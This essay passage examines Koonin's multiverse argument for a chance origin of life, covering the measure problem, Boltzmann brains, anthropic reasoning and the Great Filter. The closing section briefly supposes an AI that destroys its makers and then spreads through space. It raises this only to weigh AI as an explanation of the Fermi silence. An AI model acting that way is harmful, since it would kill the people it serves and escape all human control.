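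In a single infinite universe that is statistically the same everywhere, a natural way to define the frequency of inhabited regions is to count them inside a large sphere and let the sphere grow. The result is the same wherever the sphere is centred. This method is still a choice, because dividing infinity by infinity is ambiguous in any infinite universe, as *Cosmological Measures without Volume Weighting* (2008) points out. In *Assumptions of Randomness in Cosmology Models*, Levin suggests avoiding the choice by designating an observer first and building the universe around her. Worlds without observers are then excluded before anyone calculates a probability, which he thinks makes the tiny chance of a first self-copying system less mysterious.

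An eternally inflating multiverse offers no obviously natural way to count universes or observers, a difficulty cosmologists call the measure problem. New universes form at an ever-increasing rate, so most of those inside any cutoff may be very young, and the choice of cutoff can change the answer enormously. *Life at the Interface of Particle Physics and String Theory* (2013) describes counting methods under which universes one second younger than ours far outnumber those of our age. Under other methods, most observers are Boltzmann brains, which form by random fluctuation and have false memories.

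Boltzmann brains, observers formed by random fluctuations, could undermine Koonin's claim that evolved organisms vastly outnumber those that chance assembled whole. The claim holds while stars are shining, because evolution needs far less luck. But if space expands forever, fluctuations have unlimited time and could eventually produce more observers than evolution ever did. *Boltzmann brains and the scale-factor cutoff measure of the multiverse* (2008) finds that one counting method can keep Boltzmann brains rare, given certain assumptions about which kinds of universe are possible. Page, in *Return of the Boltzmann Brains*, describes another natural-looking method under which they are no longer rare, and according to *Measure Problem for Eternal and Non-Eternal Inflation* (2010), several leading proposals remain vulnerable to some degree.

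Few cosmologists believe that they are Boltzmann brains, so if a measure (a method of assigning probabilities in an infinite universe) predicts that most observers are Boltzmann brains, they treat that as a reason to reject it. Any measure they accept will therefore imply, as Koonin claims, that most observers evolved. But they will have chosen it partly for that reason, so it cannot independently confirm his claim.

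### Easier routes to life

Even with an agreed way of counting, the strong form has a more serious difficulty. In an infinite universe, every possible route to life succeeds somewhere, and most observers owe their existence to whichever route succeeds most often. Suppose that chance produces a translation machine in a fraction *p*_T of regions, that some easier route starts life in a fraction *p*_E, and that both are equally likely to lead to observers. The share of observers who descend from a chance translation machine is then

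*p*_T / (*p*_T + *p*_E)

For the strong form to be the likely explanation of life on Earth, *p*_E must be well below *p*_T, and so below about 10^-1018. An easier route with odds of 10^-500 would be hopeless within our observable region. It would still outnumber chance translation by 10^518 to one. (If chance translation is less improbable than Koonin calculated, this requirement loosens by the same factor.)

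Our not knowing of an easier route to life doesn't show that every route is this improbable. Lacki observes that the less probable a proposed route is, the more bizarre the alternatives that can compete with it. He imagines a pool on the early Earth that makes ribose, the sugar in RNA, while meteorites from four different planets happen to deliver the four bases. He admits that this sounds silly but thinks that, if such planets exist, it is probably more likely than a primitive cell forming through random thermal fluctuations. He concludes that at such low probabilities, it is practically impossible to prove that life has only one improbable way to start.

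How much this weakens Koonin's argument depends on what counts as evidence. Suppose someone is 99 percent sure that life can begin only if translation arises by chance, and gives a 1 percent probability to an easier route that succeeds in one region in 10^18. If the evidence is only that some observers exist, the probability of the easier route stays at 1 percent, because an infinite universe is certain to contain observers either way.

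The self-indication assumption gives a very different answer. It tells people to favour hypotheses in proportion to how many observers they predict. In any large volume of space, the easier route produces 10^1000 times as many inhabited regions, so the odds in its favour become

(0.01 / 0.99) × 10^1000 ≈ 10^998 to 1

The initial 99 percent confidence hardly matters. Treating the presence of life in this particular region as evidence gives the same odds, because life is 10^1000 times more likely to occur there if the easier route exists.

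The self-indication assumption compares numbers of observers, and in an infinite universe both numbers are infinite, so it needs a solution to the measure problem or at least an agreed volume in which to count. Lacki also objects that it gives a small universe so little weight that no realistic evidence could persuade its followers that the universe is small. The strong form fails even without this assumption. The probability of the easier route stays at 1 percent only because the example started there, and someone who began at 50 percent would stay at 50. The case against easier routes has to come from chemistry and biology, because an infinite universe adds nothing to it.

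### From improbable life to a vast universe

Koonin starts with a cosmological model and asks what it would allow in biology. The reverse inference, from the improbability of life to a vast universe, is more controversial. It may commit what the philosopher Ian Hacking called the inverse gambler's fallacy. For example, a man walks into a room, sees someone roll a double six, and concludes that the dice must have been rolling for a long time. He is wrong, because earlier rolls do not affect this one. Hacking applied this criticism to theories in which universes follow one another, and Roger White later extended it to universes that exist side by side.

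One reply is that nobody can observe a lifeless region. The man's inference would be sound if someone had called him into the room as soon as a double six came up. White answered with an example in which each sleeper has a partner who rolls dice. Waking is evidence of many rolls if a sleeper wakes when anyone rolls a double six, but not if she wakes only when her own partner does. White thought that we resemble the sleeper who depends on her own partner, because other universes do not improve the odds in ours. Some defenders of the inference respond that she is more likely to be among the sleepers if there are more of them, which is close to the self-indication assumption. The repeating universe of Garriga and Vilenkin complicates matters further because it contains exact copies of every observer, none of whom can tell which region is "this one".

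Koonin used an infinite multiverse to explain how life could arise despite a low probability. Krakauer read the argument in reverse, as using the low probability to support an infinite multiverse. An argument in that direction would be open to Hacking's charge. Koonin told his fourth reviewer, Itai Yanai, that anthropic reasoning was secondary to the cosmological model, and that his own proposal would need drastic revision if the model failed.

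Lacki shows how much the reverse inference depends on starting assumptions. He supposes that intelligent life needs *n* independent conditions, each with a probability of one half, so that a suitable site produces it with probability 2^-*n*. Nobody knows even the order of magnitude of *n*, so he spreads his belief evenly across the orders of magnitude, which is the log log prior of his title. If the universe is effectively infinite and the number of possible genomes sets the lower limit on the probability, this prior gives an 18 percent chance that other intelligent life exists in the observable region. Other assumptions give chances from 1.4 to 47 percent.

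He then drops the assumption of an infinite universe and treats the number of sites, *M*, as unknown too. If each site produces intelligence with probability *q*, the chance that it arises at least once is

1 − e^(−*qM*)

Our existence therefore rules out, in practice, a small universe combined with a tiny *q*, but not either one alone. If Lacki starts with equal weight on all combinations (on a doubly logarithmic scale), he ends up favouring a large universe or a high *q*, but not especially both. A large universe becomes much more likely if he insists on his log log prior for *q*, and a high *q* does if he instead insists on an even spread for the size of the universe. Under the first two choices, discovering aliens would remove the reason to favour a large universe.

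### Whether improbability needs explaining

Most researchers assume that life did not arise by chance, and they assumed this before they had a better theory. In *Does origins of life research rest on a mistake?* (2007), White argues that they have no good reason to. An improbable event counts against chance only if some alternative makes it more probable. Pebbles sorted by size along a beach suggest the action of waves, and pebbles arranged as a smiling stick figure suggest a person. A haphazard scatter may be just as improbable, but it suggests no alternative to chance. Scientists exclude a designer, and White sees no reason why blind physical laws should favour life over any other arrangement of molecules. He concludes that those who exclude purpose should be content to attribute life to chance.

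Knab, in *Origins of Life Research Does Not Rest on a Mistake*, replies that evidence can favour bias over chance even if nobody knows the direction of the bias. The probability of two heads in a row is 1/4 for a fair coin and 1/3 for a coin equally likely to have any degree of bias, so two heads count against fairness. A single head would not, and we know of only one origin of life. Knab answers that the repeated parts in self-replicating molecules are also a sign of bias. That may be a reason to look for chemistry that favours nucleotides, but it does little to answer Koonin, who takes nucleotides for granted and asks how they came to be in a working order.

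Knab's second reply is stronger. Even if the evidence doesn't change the probability of the chance hypothesis, that probability may have been low from the start. We know little about the conditions in which life began, and Knab thinks we should have given roughly equal weight to the possibility that they made life likely or inevitable. Life's existence then favours that possibility overwhelmingly, and researchers are right to look for the reason. An infinite universe weakens this argument if the evidence is only that life exists somewhere, since chance then predicts it just as well. But it gives no reason to stop looking, because if there is an easier route to life, life on Earth probably took it.

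### Intelligent design

Much of Bapteste's review concerned how the paper might help advocates of intelligent design, who hold that life is too complex to have arisen without a designer. Koonin expected them to cite it whatever he wrote. He said the only way to prevent that was to stop publishing on hard problems in evolution.

The Christian philosopher William Lane Craig uses Koonin's argument to argue for theism in *Biological Evolution in an Infinite Multiverse* (2025). He quotes Koonin's statement that it is effectively impossible for a translation machine to arise by chance, but rejects Koonin's appeal to an infinite multiverse. Craig argues that such a multiverse contains infinitely many worlds of every kind, so Koonin cannot say that evolved organisms are more common than organisms that came into existence fully formed. He adds that we could not know that we are not Boltzmann brains.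 Craig concludes that the appeal to a multiverse is self-defeating, and that the difficulty disappears if God decides which universes exist.

Craig is right that Koonin needs a measure. But two infinite collections can still differ in frequency. In any large volume of space during the era of stars, evolved life would be far more common than Boltzmann brains. Boltzmann brains are also a problem for certain cosmological models, however easily life begins. Koonin applied "impossible" to one way life could begin, within a single observable region. In the same paper, he denied that translation was "irreducibly complex", a term design advocates use for such systems, and accepted that biologists might yet find how it evolved.

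If the universe is infinite, Koonin's argument makes a designer unnecessary for explaining the origin of life, but it cannot show that there wasn't one. He therefore claimed too much when he answered the design argument by saying that chance followed by selection "leaves no room whatsoever" for a designer.

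## What a rare origin of life would mean for the Great Filter

If life almost never starts, that would explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations. It would also change what this lack of evidence implies about humanity's future.

### The silent sky

The economist Robin Hanson gave the Great Filter its name. In *The Great Filter* (1998), he observed that life on Earth spreads into every niche it can reach, and he expected our descendants to do the same in space. He thought they had at least a one in a thousand chance of starting, within a million years, an expansion at close to the speed of light that would visibly alter stars and galaxies. If anyone had done this early enough in our cosmic past, we would notice, but astronomers see a universe that physical processes without life explain well.

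Hanson listed nine steps from dead matter to such an expansion: the right star system, something that reproduces (such as RNA), simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains, our present state, and the expansion itself. Since nobody seems to have completed the path, at least one step must be extremely improbable. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in *The Great Filter*, work through one of his illustrations, in which nine biological steps and two others each have a 1 percent chance. The odds of completing the whole path are then 10^-22 per star, which is low enough to explain the silence, since the observable region has about 10^22 stars.

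We have already been lucky if the improbable steps are behind us, but if they are ahead, almost every civilization at our stage fails to expand, and ours probably will too. Hanson thought evidence of aliens would probably be bad news, because the easier it was to get this far, the worse our prospects are.

A lack of radio signals would be weak evidence on its own. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (Spahn and Teufl, 2026) modelled the chance that Earth would have received a signal by now. Across a wide range of assumptions, the median chance was below 42 percent, and it fell below 6 percent if other planets take as long as Earth did to produce a technological civilization. Hanson relies instead on the absence of visible expansion, and expansion would be much harder to miss than a signal. But he accepted that if travel between the stars is far harder than it looks, the sky could be silent even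 though civilizations survive.

Koonin's breakthrough system belongs at Hanson's second step. If the chance of one forming in the observable region really is below 10^-1018, this step alone explains why we see no other civilizations. We should expect to see none even if every origin of life led to a civilization that spread across the universe.

A much less extreme figure would also explain the silence, and Totani offers his own model as such an explanation. If life needs an RNA of 40 nucleotides, his baseline gives one origin per 10^39 stars, or about 10^-17 origins per observable region. He adds that this would not make Earth special in the universe as a whole, because life would have started on countless planets too far away for us to see.

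### Why a rare origin would not make the future safe

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that life is too rare for us to expect any elsewhere in the observable region. She also thinks there is an independent 50 percent chance of a harsh future, one that stops nearly every civilization at our stage from expanding. For simplicity, she assumes that no other past step is hard. This gives four equally likely combinations, and seeing no other civilizations rules out only common life with a mild future. Two of the three remaining combinations have a harsh future, so the probability she gives to one rises from 50 to 67 percent.

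In general, if *r* is her initial credence in rare life and *h* her initial credence in a harsh future, the silence raises the latter to

*h* / (*r* + *h* − *rh*)

| Initial credence in rare life | Credence in a harsh future, starting from 50% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 100% | 50% |

The more confident she is that life is rare, the less the silence should worry her. Even if she is certain, though, her credence in a harsh future falls only to the 50 percent she started with. A rare origin means the silence is no longer evidence of danger, but she still has her other reasons for expecting a harsh future, such as nuclear war and engineered pathogens. Bostrom (2008) likewise notes in *Where Are They?* that intelligent life may be both extremely unlikely to arise and extremely unlikely to survive long enough to colonize space.

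### What Koonin's number adds

The lack of detected civilizations need not be surprising, even if nobody knows how rare life is. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, examined the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations in our galaxy by multiplying seven factors, from the rate of star formation to how long such civilizations last. People usually enter a single best guess for each factor, and the paper uses a toy example with nine factors to show how badly this can mislead. If every factor is 0.1, each star has a one in a billion chance of producing a civilization. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 × 10^-44. If each factor is instead equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2, its average is still 0.1, but the chance of an empty galaxy is 21 percent.

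Uncertainty about the origin of life is far greater than this. Sandberg and colleagues put it at 200 orders of magnitude or more, because nobody knows the rate of the crucial reactions or how much suitable material they had. In their model, the typical number of origins per habitable planet has a median of one and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Before considering the silence, this gives a 38 percent credence that we are alone in the observable region. They then updated on several kinds of evidence separately:

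| Evidence | Credence that we are alone | Median share of habitable planets with life | Median lifespan of civilizations (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 0.64 | 1,000,000 |
| No signals from 1,000 stars | 39% | 0.09 | 860,000 |
| Nobody within 59 light years | 42% | 3 × 10^-6 | 450,000 |
| No galaxy-wide engineering in a survey | 54% | 4 × 10^-19 | 900,000 |
| Nobody has settled our part of the galaxy | 85% | 3 × 10^-38 | 1,000,000 |

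The apparent absence of alien civilizations drastically lowers the estimate for life's origin but hardly changes the estimate for how long civilizations last, because the evidence shifts the most uncertain factor most. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that this absence is very weak evidence that we will soon go extinct. That would change if researchers narrowed the uncertainty about the past steps to less than about seven orders of magnitude, for example by showing that life starts easily.

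Their main text does not cite Koonin, who plays little part in this debate (Totani is unusual in citing both papers). Their conclusion does not depend on his number either. Spread over 10^21 habitable planets, his figure is about 10^-1039 per planet, some 21 standard deviations below their median. Their model therefore gives practically no weight to odds as low as his, yet it still makes an empty universe plausible. A broad tail of low values is enough for that, and whether the odds are 10^-40 or 10^-1039 makes no difference to what we should expect to see.

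Koonin's calculation helps explain why such a tail is reasonable. In his formula, being unsure of the specified length by about 330 nucleotides produces 200 orders of magnitude of uncertainty. Sandberg and colleagues also consider that RNA-based life may be common but rarely develop translation. Laboratory evidence that RNA can easily start copying itself would therefore not settle whether life like ours is common.

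### Clues from timing

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that the timing of our arrival suggests that intelligent life is rare. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) set out his reasoning in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. Humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's life of some 10 billion years. If intelligent life typically took far less time than that to evolve, we should have appeared much earlier. It would be a strange coincidence if it typically took about as long as a star lasts. Carter therefore concluded that it typically takes far longer, and that we are one of the rare cases in which it evolved in time.

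The mathematics has a surprising consequence. Suppose that evolution must complete *n* hard steps in order within a time *T*, and that step *i* has a small constant rate λ_i. The probability of success is then about

λ_1 × λ_2 × … × λ_*n* × *T*^*n* / *n*!

The rates of the hard steps only scale the overall probability of success, so they cancel when we consider only the planets that succeeded. If a planet has time *T* to complete *n* hard steps, each step on the successful planets takes the same average time, *T* / (*n* + 1), however hard it was, and the same average time is left over at the end. Hanson gives the example of someone with an hour to pick five locks that would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the rare cases where he opens them all, the last two take about 0.24 hours each on average.

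Timing can therefore suggest the number of hard steps, but not their difficulty. If Earth has about 0.9 billion habitable years left out of 5.3 billion, the formula gives about five hard steps. A more recent estimate of 1.8 billion years left gives two or three. Neither result helps decide between Koonin's figure and one a thousand orders of magnitude larger.

Life's early appearance seems to be better evidence that it starts easily. In *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (abiogenesis is the origin of life from non-living matter), Kipping (2025) uses a recent estimate that the last common ancestor of all life lived 4.2 billion years ago, only about 0.2 billion years after the oceans formed. Such an early date is no surprise if life starts quickly. If both life and intelligence are slow to arise, the probability of such an early start on a planet that produces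 observers is about 2*t* / *T*, or roughly 1 in 13, where *t* is the 0.2 billion years. The odds therefore favour a fast start by at least 13 to 1.

Someone who began undecided should now be 93 percent confident that life starts quickly on planets like Earth, while someone who began 90 percent confident that it starts slowly should still be 41 percent confident of that. Kipping warns that the date may be wrong and that conditions like Earth's may be very rare. He also treats everything between the first life and intelligence as a single step. He does not consider the case of four hard steps after the origin of life, for which the same reasoning gives odds of *T* / 5*t*, or only about 5 to 1.

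Once life is rare, the evidence also stops counting against even slower rates. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, found life's early appearance on Earth consistent with an arbitrarily low probability of life starting. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, reach a similar conclusion, but add a factor like Lacki's for the chance that any observers exist. This factor penalises only rates so low that no observers would be expected anywhere, so in an infinite universe it does not penalise even Koonin's rate.

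### Whether the early steps were hard at all

Mills and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. The usual candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. Each seems to have happened only once, which many people take as a sign of improbability. Mills and colleagues suggest instead that earlier successes may have died out without leaving a trace, or that the first success may have used up the resources or changed the planet so much that the step couldn't happen again. For example, life eventually filled the air with oxygen, which destroyed the conditions in which life began. They cite an estimate that life could have started at least ten times on Earth with only one lineage surviving.

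On this view, humans appeared late because the planet took billions of years to become suitable for them. Mills and colleagues show that a single surviving family tree is poor evidence for a rare origin of life, though they do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Their suggestion that their case undermines the Great Filter is less convincing, because Hanson infers the filter from the absence of visible alien civilizations and uses the timing argument only to help locate it. If none of the past steps was hard, something else must explain why nobody has visibly expanded, and the filter is more likely to lie in our future.

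Among recent proposals, *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to Koonin's concern with translation. They conjecture that the two main obstacles were the genetic code and symbolic language. Their reason is that a code is useless without something to read it, and in cells the code itself specifies the machinery that reads it, so both have to become stable together. Carter had also named the genetic code as a hard step, but it does not appear on Hanson's list.

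Prokopenko and colleagues compare this point of stability to a saddle, which evolving systems can approach only along a narrow path and otherwise tend to slide away from. Koonin's second paradox involves much the same circularity, but he derives his tiny probability from assembling one exact sequence at random, whereas Prokopenko's group describes a difficulty for systems that are already evolving. Their argument may support the idea that translation is rare, but not Koonin's figure of 10^-1018. Humans have already passed both obstacles, so if the conjecture is right, much of the filter is behind us.

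### What finding life elsewhere would change

Finding life of independent origin on Mars would nearly refute the strong form of Koonin's argument, but Bostrom argues that it would also be bad news for humanity. If life started twice in one solar system, it must have started millions of times across the galaxy, so the filter is less likely to lie at life's origin and more likely to lie ahead of us. Fossils of complex animals would be worse news than microbes because they would show that more of the evolutionary steps are easy. Hanson (2021), in *Seeing ANYTHING other than huge-civ is bad news*, extends this argument to the discovery of anything short of an enormous, visible civilization.

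How bad the news would be depends on whether other past steps could also be the filter. In the example with only two possible filters, the discovery would raise the credence in a harsh future to 100 percent. If we add an independent 50 percent credence that some later step, such as the origin of complex cells, was hard enough to explain the silence, the discovery raises the credence in a harsh future from 57 percent to 67 percent. This increase is much smaller because complex cells could still be the filter.

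We would learn little from Martian life that shared an ancestor with ours, since rocks could have carried microbes between the planets. Totani says the discovery of an independent origin would also imply some way of building long RNAs much faster than adding nucleotides at random, a process that could make life common.

### Whether our existence favours a late filter

In 2010 Katja Grace argued that the self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses that predict more observers, also favours a late filter, meaning one that lies ahead of us. We might see no other civilizations because life rarely begins, or because life is common but rarely gets past our stage. The second explanation implies far more civilizations at our stage. If the alternative is that life is as rare as Koonin's figure implies, anyone who accepts the assumption should be almost certain that the filter is ahead, whatever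 biologists discover about the early steps.

Brewer and colleagues reject this kind of reasoning. They imagine a reasoner, Alice, who takes all her memories as evidence. The more observers there are, the more likely it is that one of them has exactly those memories. But the chance of selecting her from among them falls in the same proportion, so the two effects cancel. Her existence is then evidence only that the universe was likely to produce at least one observer, which can be true under both explanations of the silence.

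Rejecting the self-indication assumption in this way removes one argument for a bleak future but restores another, a mild form of the doomsday argument. This argument infers from our place in the order of human births that the total number of humans is probably not vastly larger than the number born so far.

Grace's late filter need not be extinction. Civilizations that survive indefinitely but never expand would also explain the silence. Just as many civilizations would pass through our stage in that case as if they went extinct, so the self-indication assumption gives no reason to favor extinction over this possibility.

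### Artificial intelligence

Some people argue that since blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers should be able to produce it too. The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that this may not follow, because anthropic selection means observers would see that success even if evolution fails almost everywhere else. According to LessWrong's entry on the Great Filter, they used Hanson's results to help estimate how hard AI would be to create. Those results suggest, for example, that our ancestors passed at most one hard step in the last hundred million years. A rare origin of life would not itself make AI harder to build, because engineers do not have to wait for dead matter to start copying itself.

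AI also appears on lists of possible late filters, including those by Bostrom and by Wilman and colleagues. But an AI that destroyed its makers might spread through space in their place. Hanson expected that machine intelligences could colonize the stars, and Bostrom thought self-copying probes under AI control were the most likely means of doing so. To explain why we see no signs of alien civilizations, AI would have to destroy or halt nearly every civilization and then almost never expand visibly itself. AI is therefore a poor candidate for the filter, though this isn't evidence that AI is safe.
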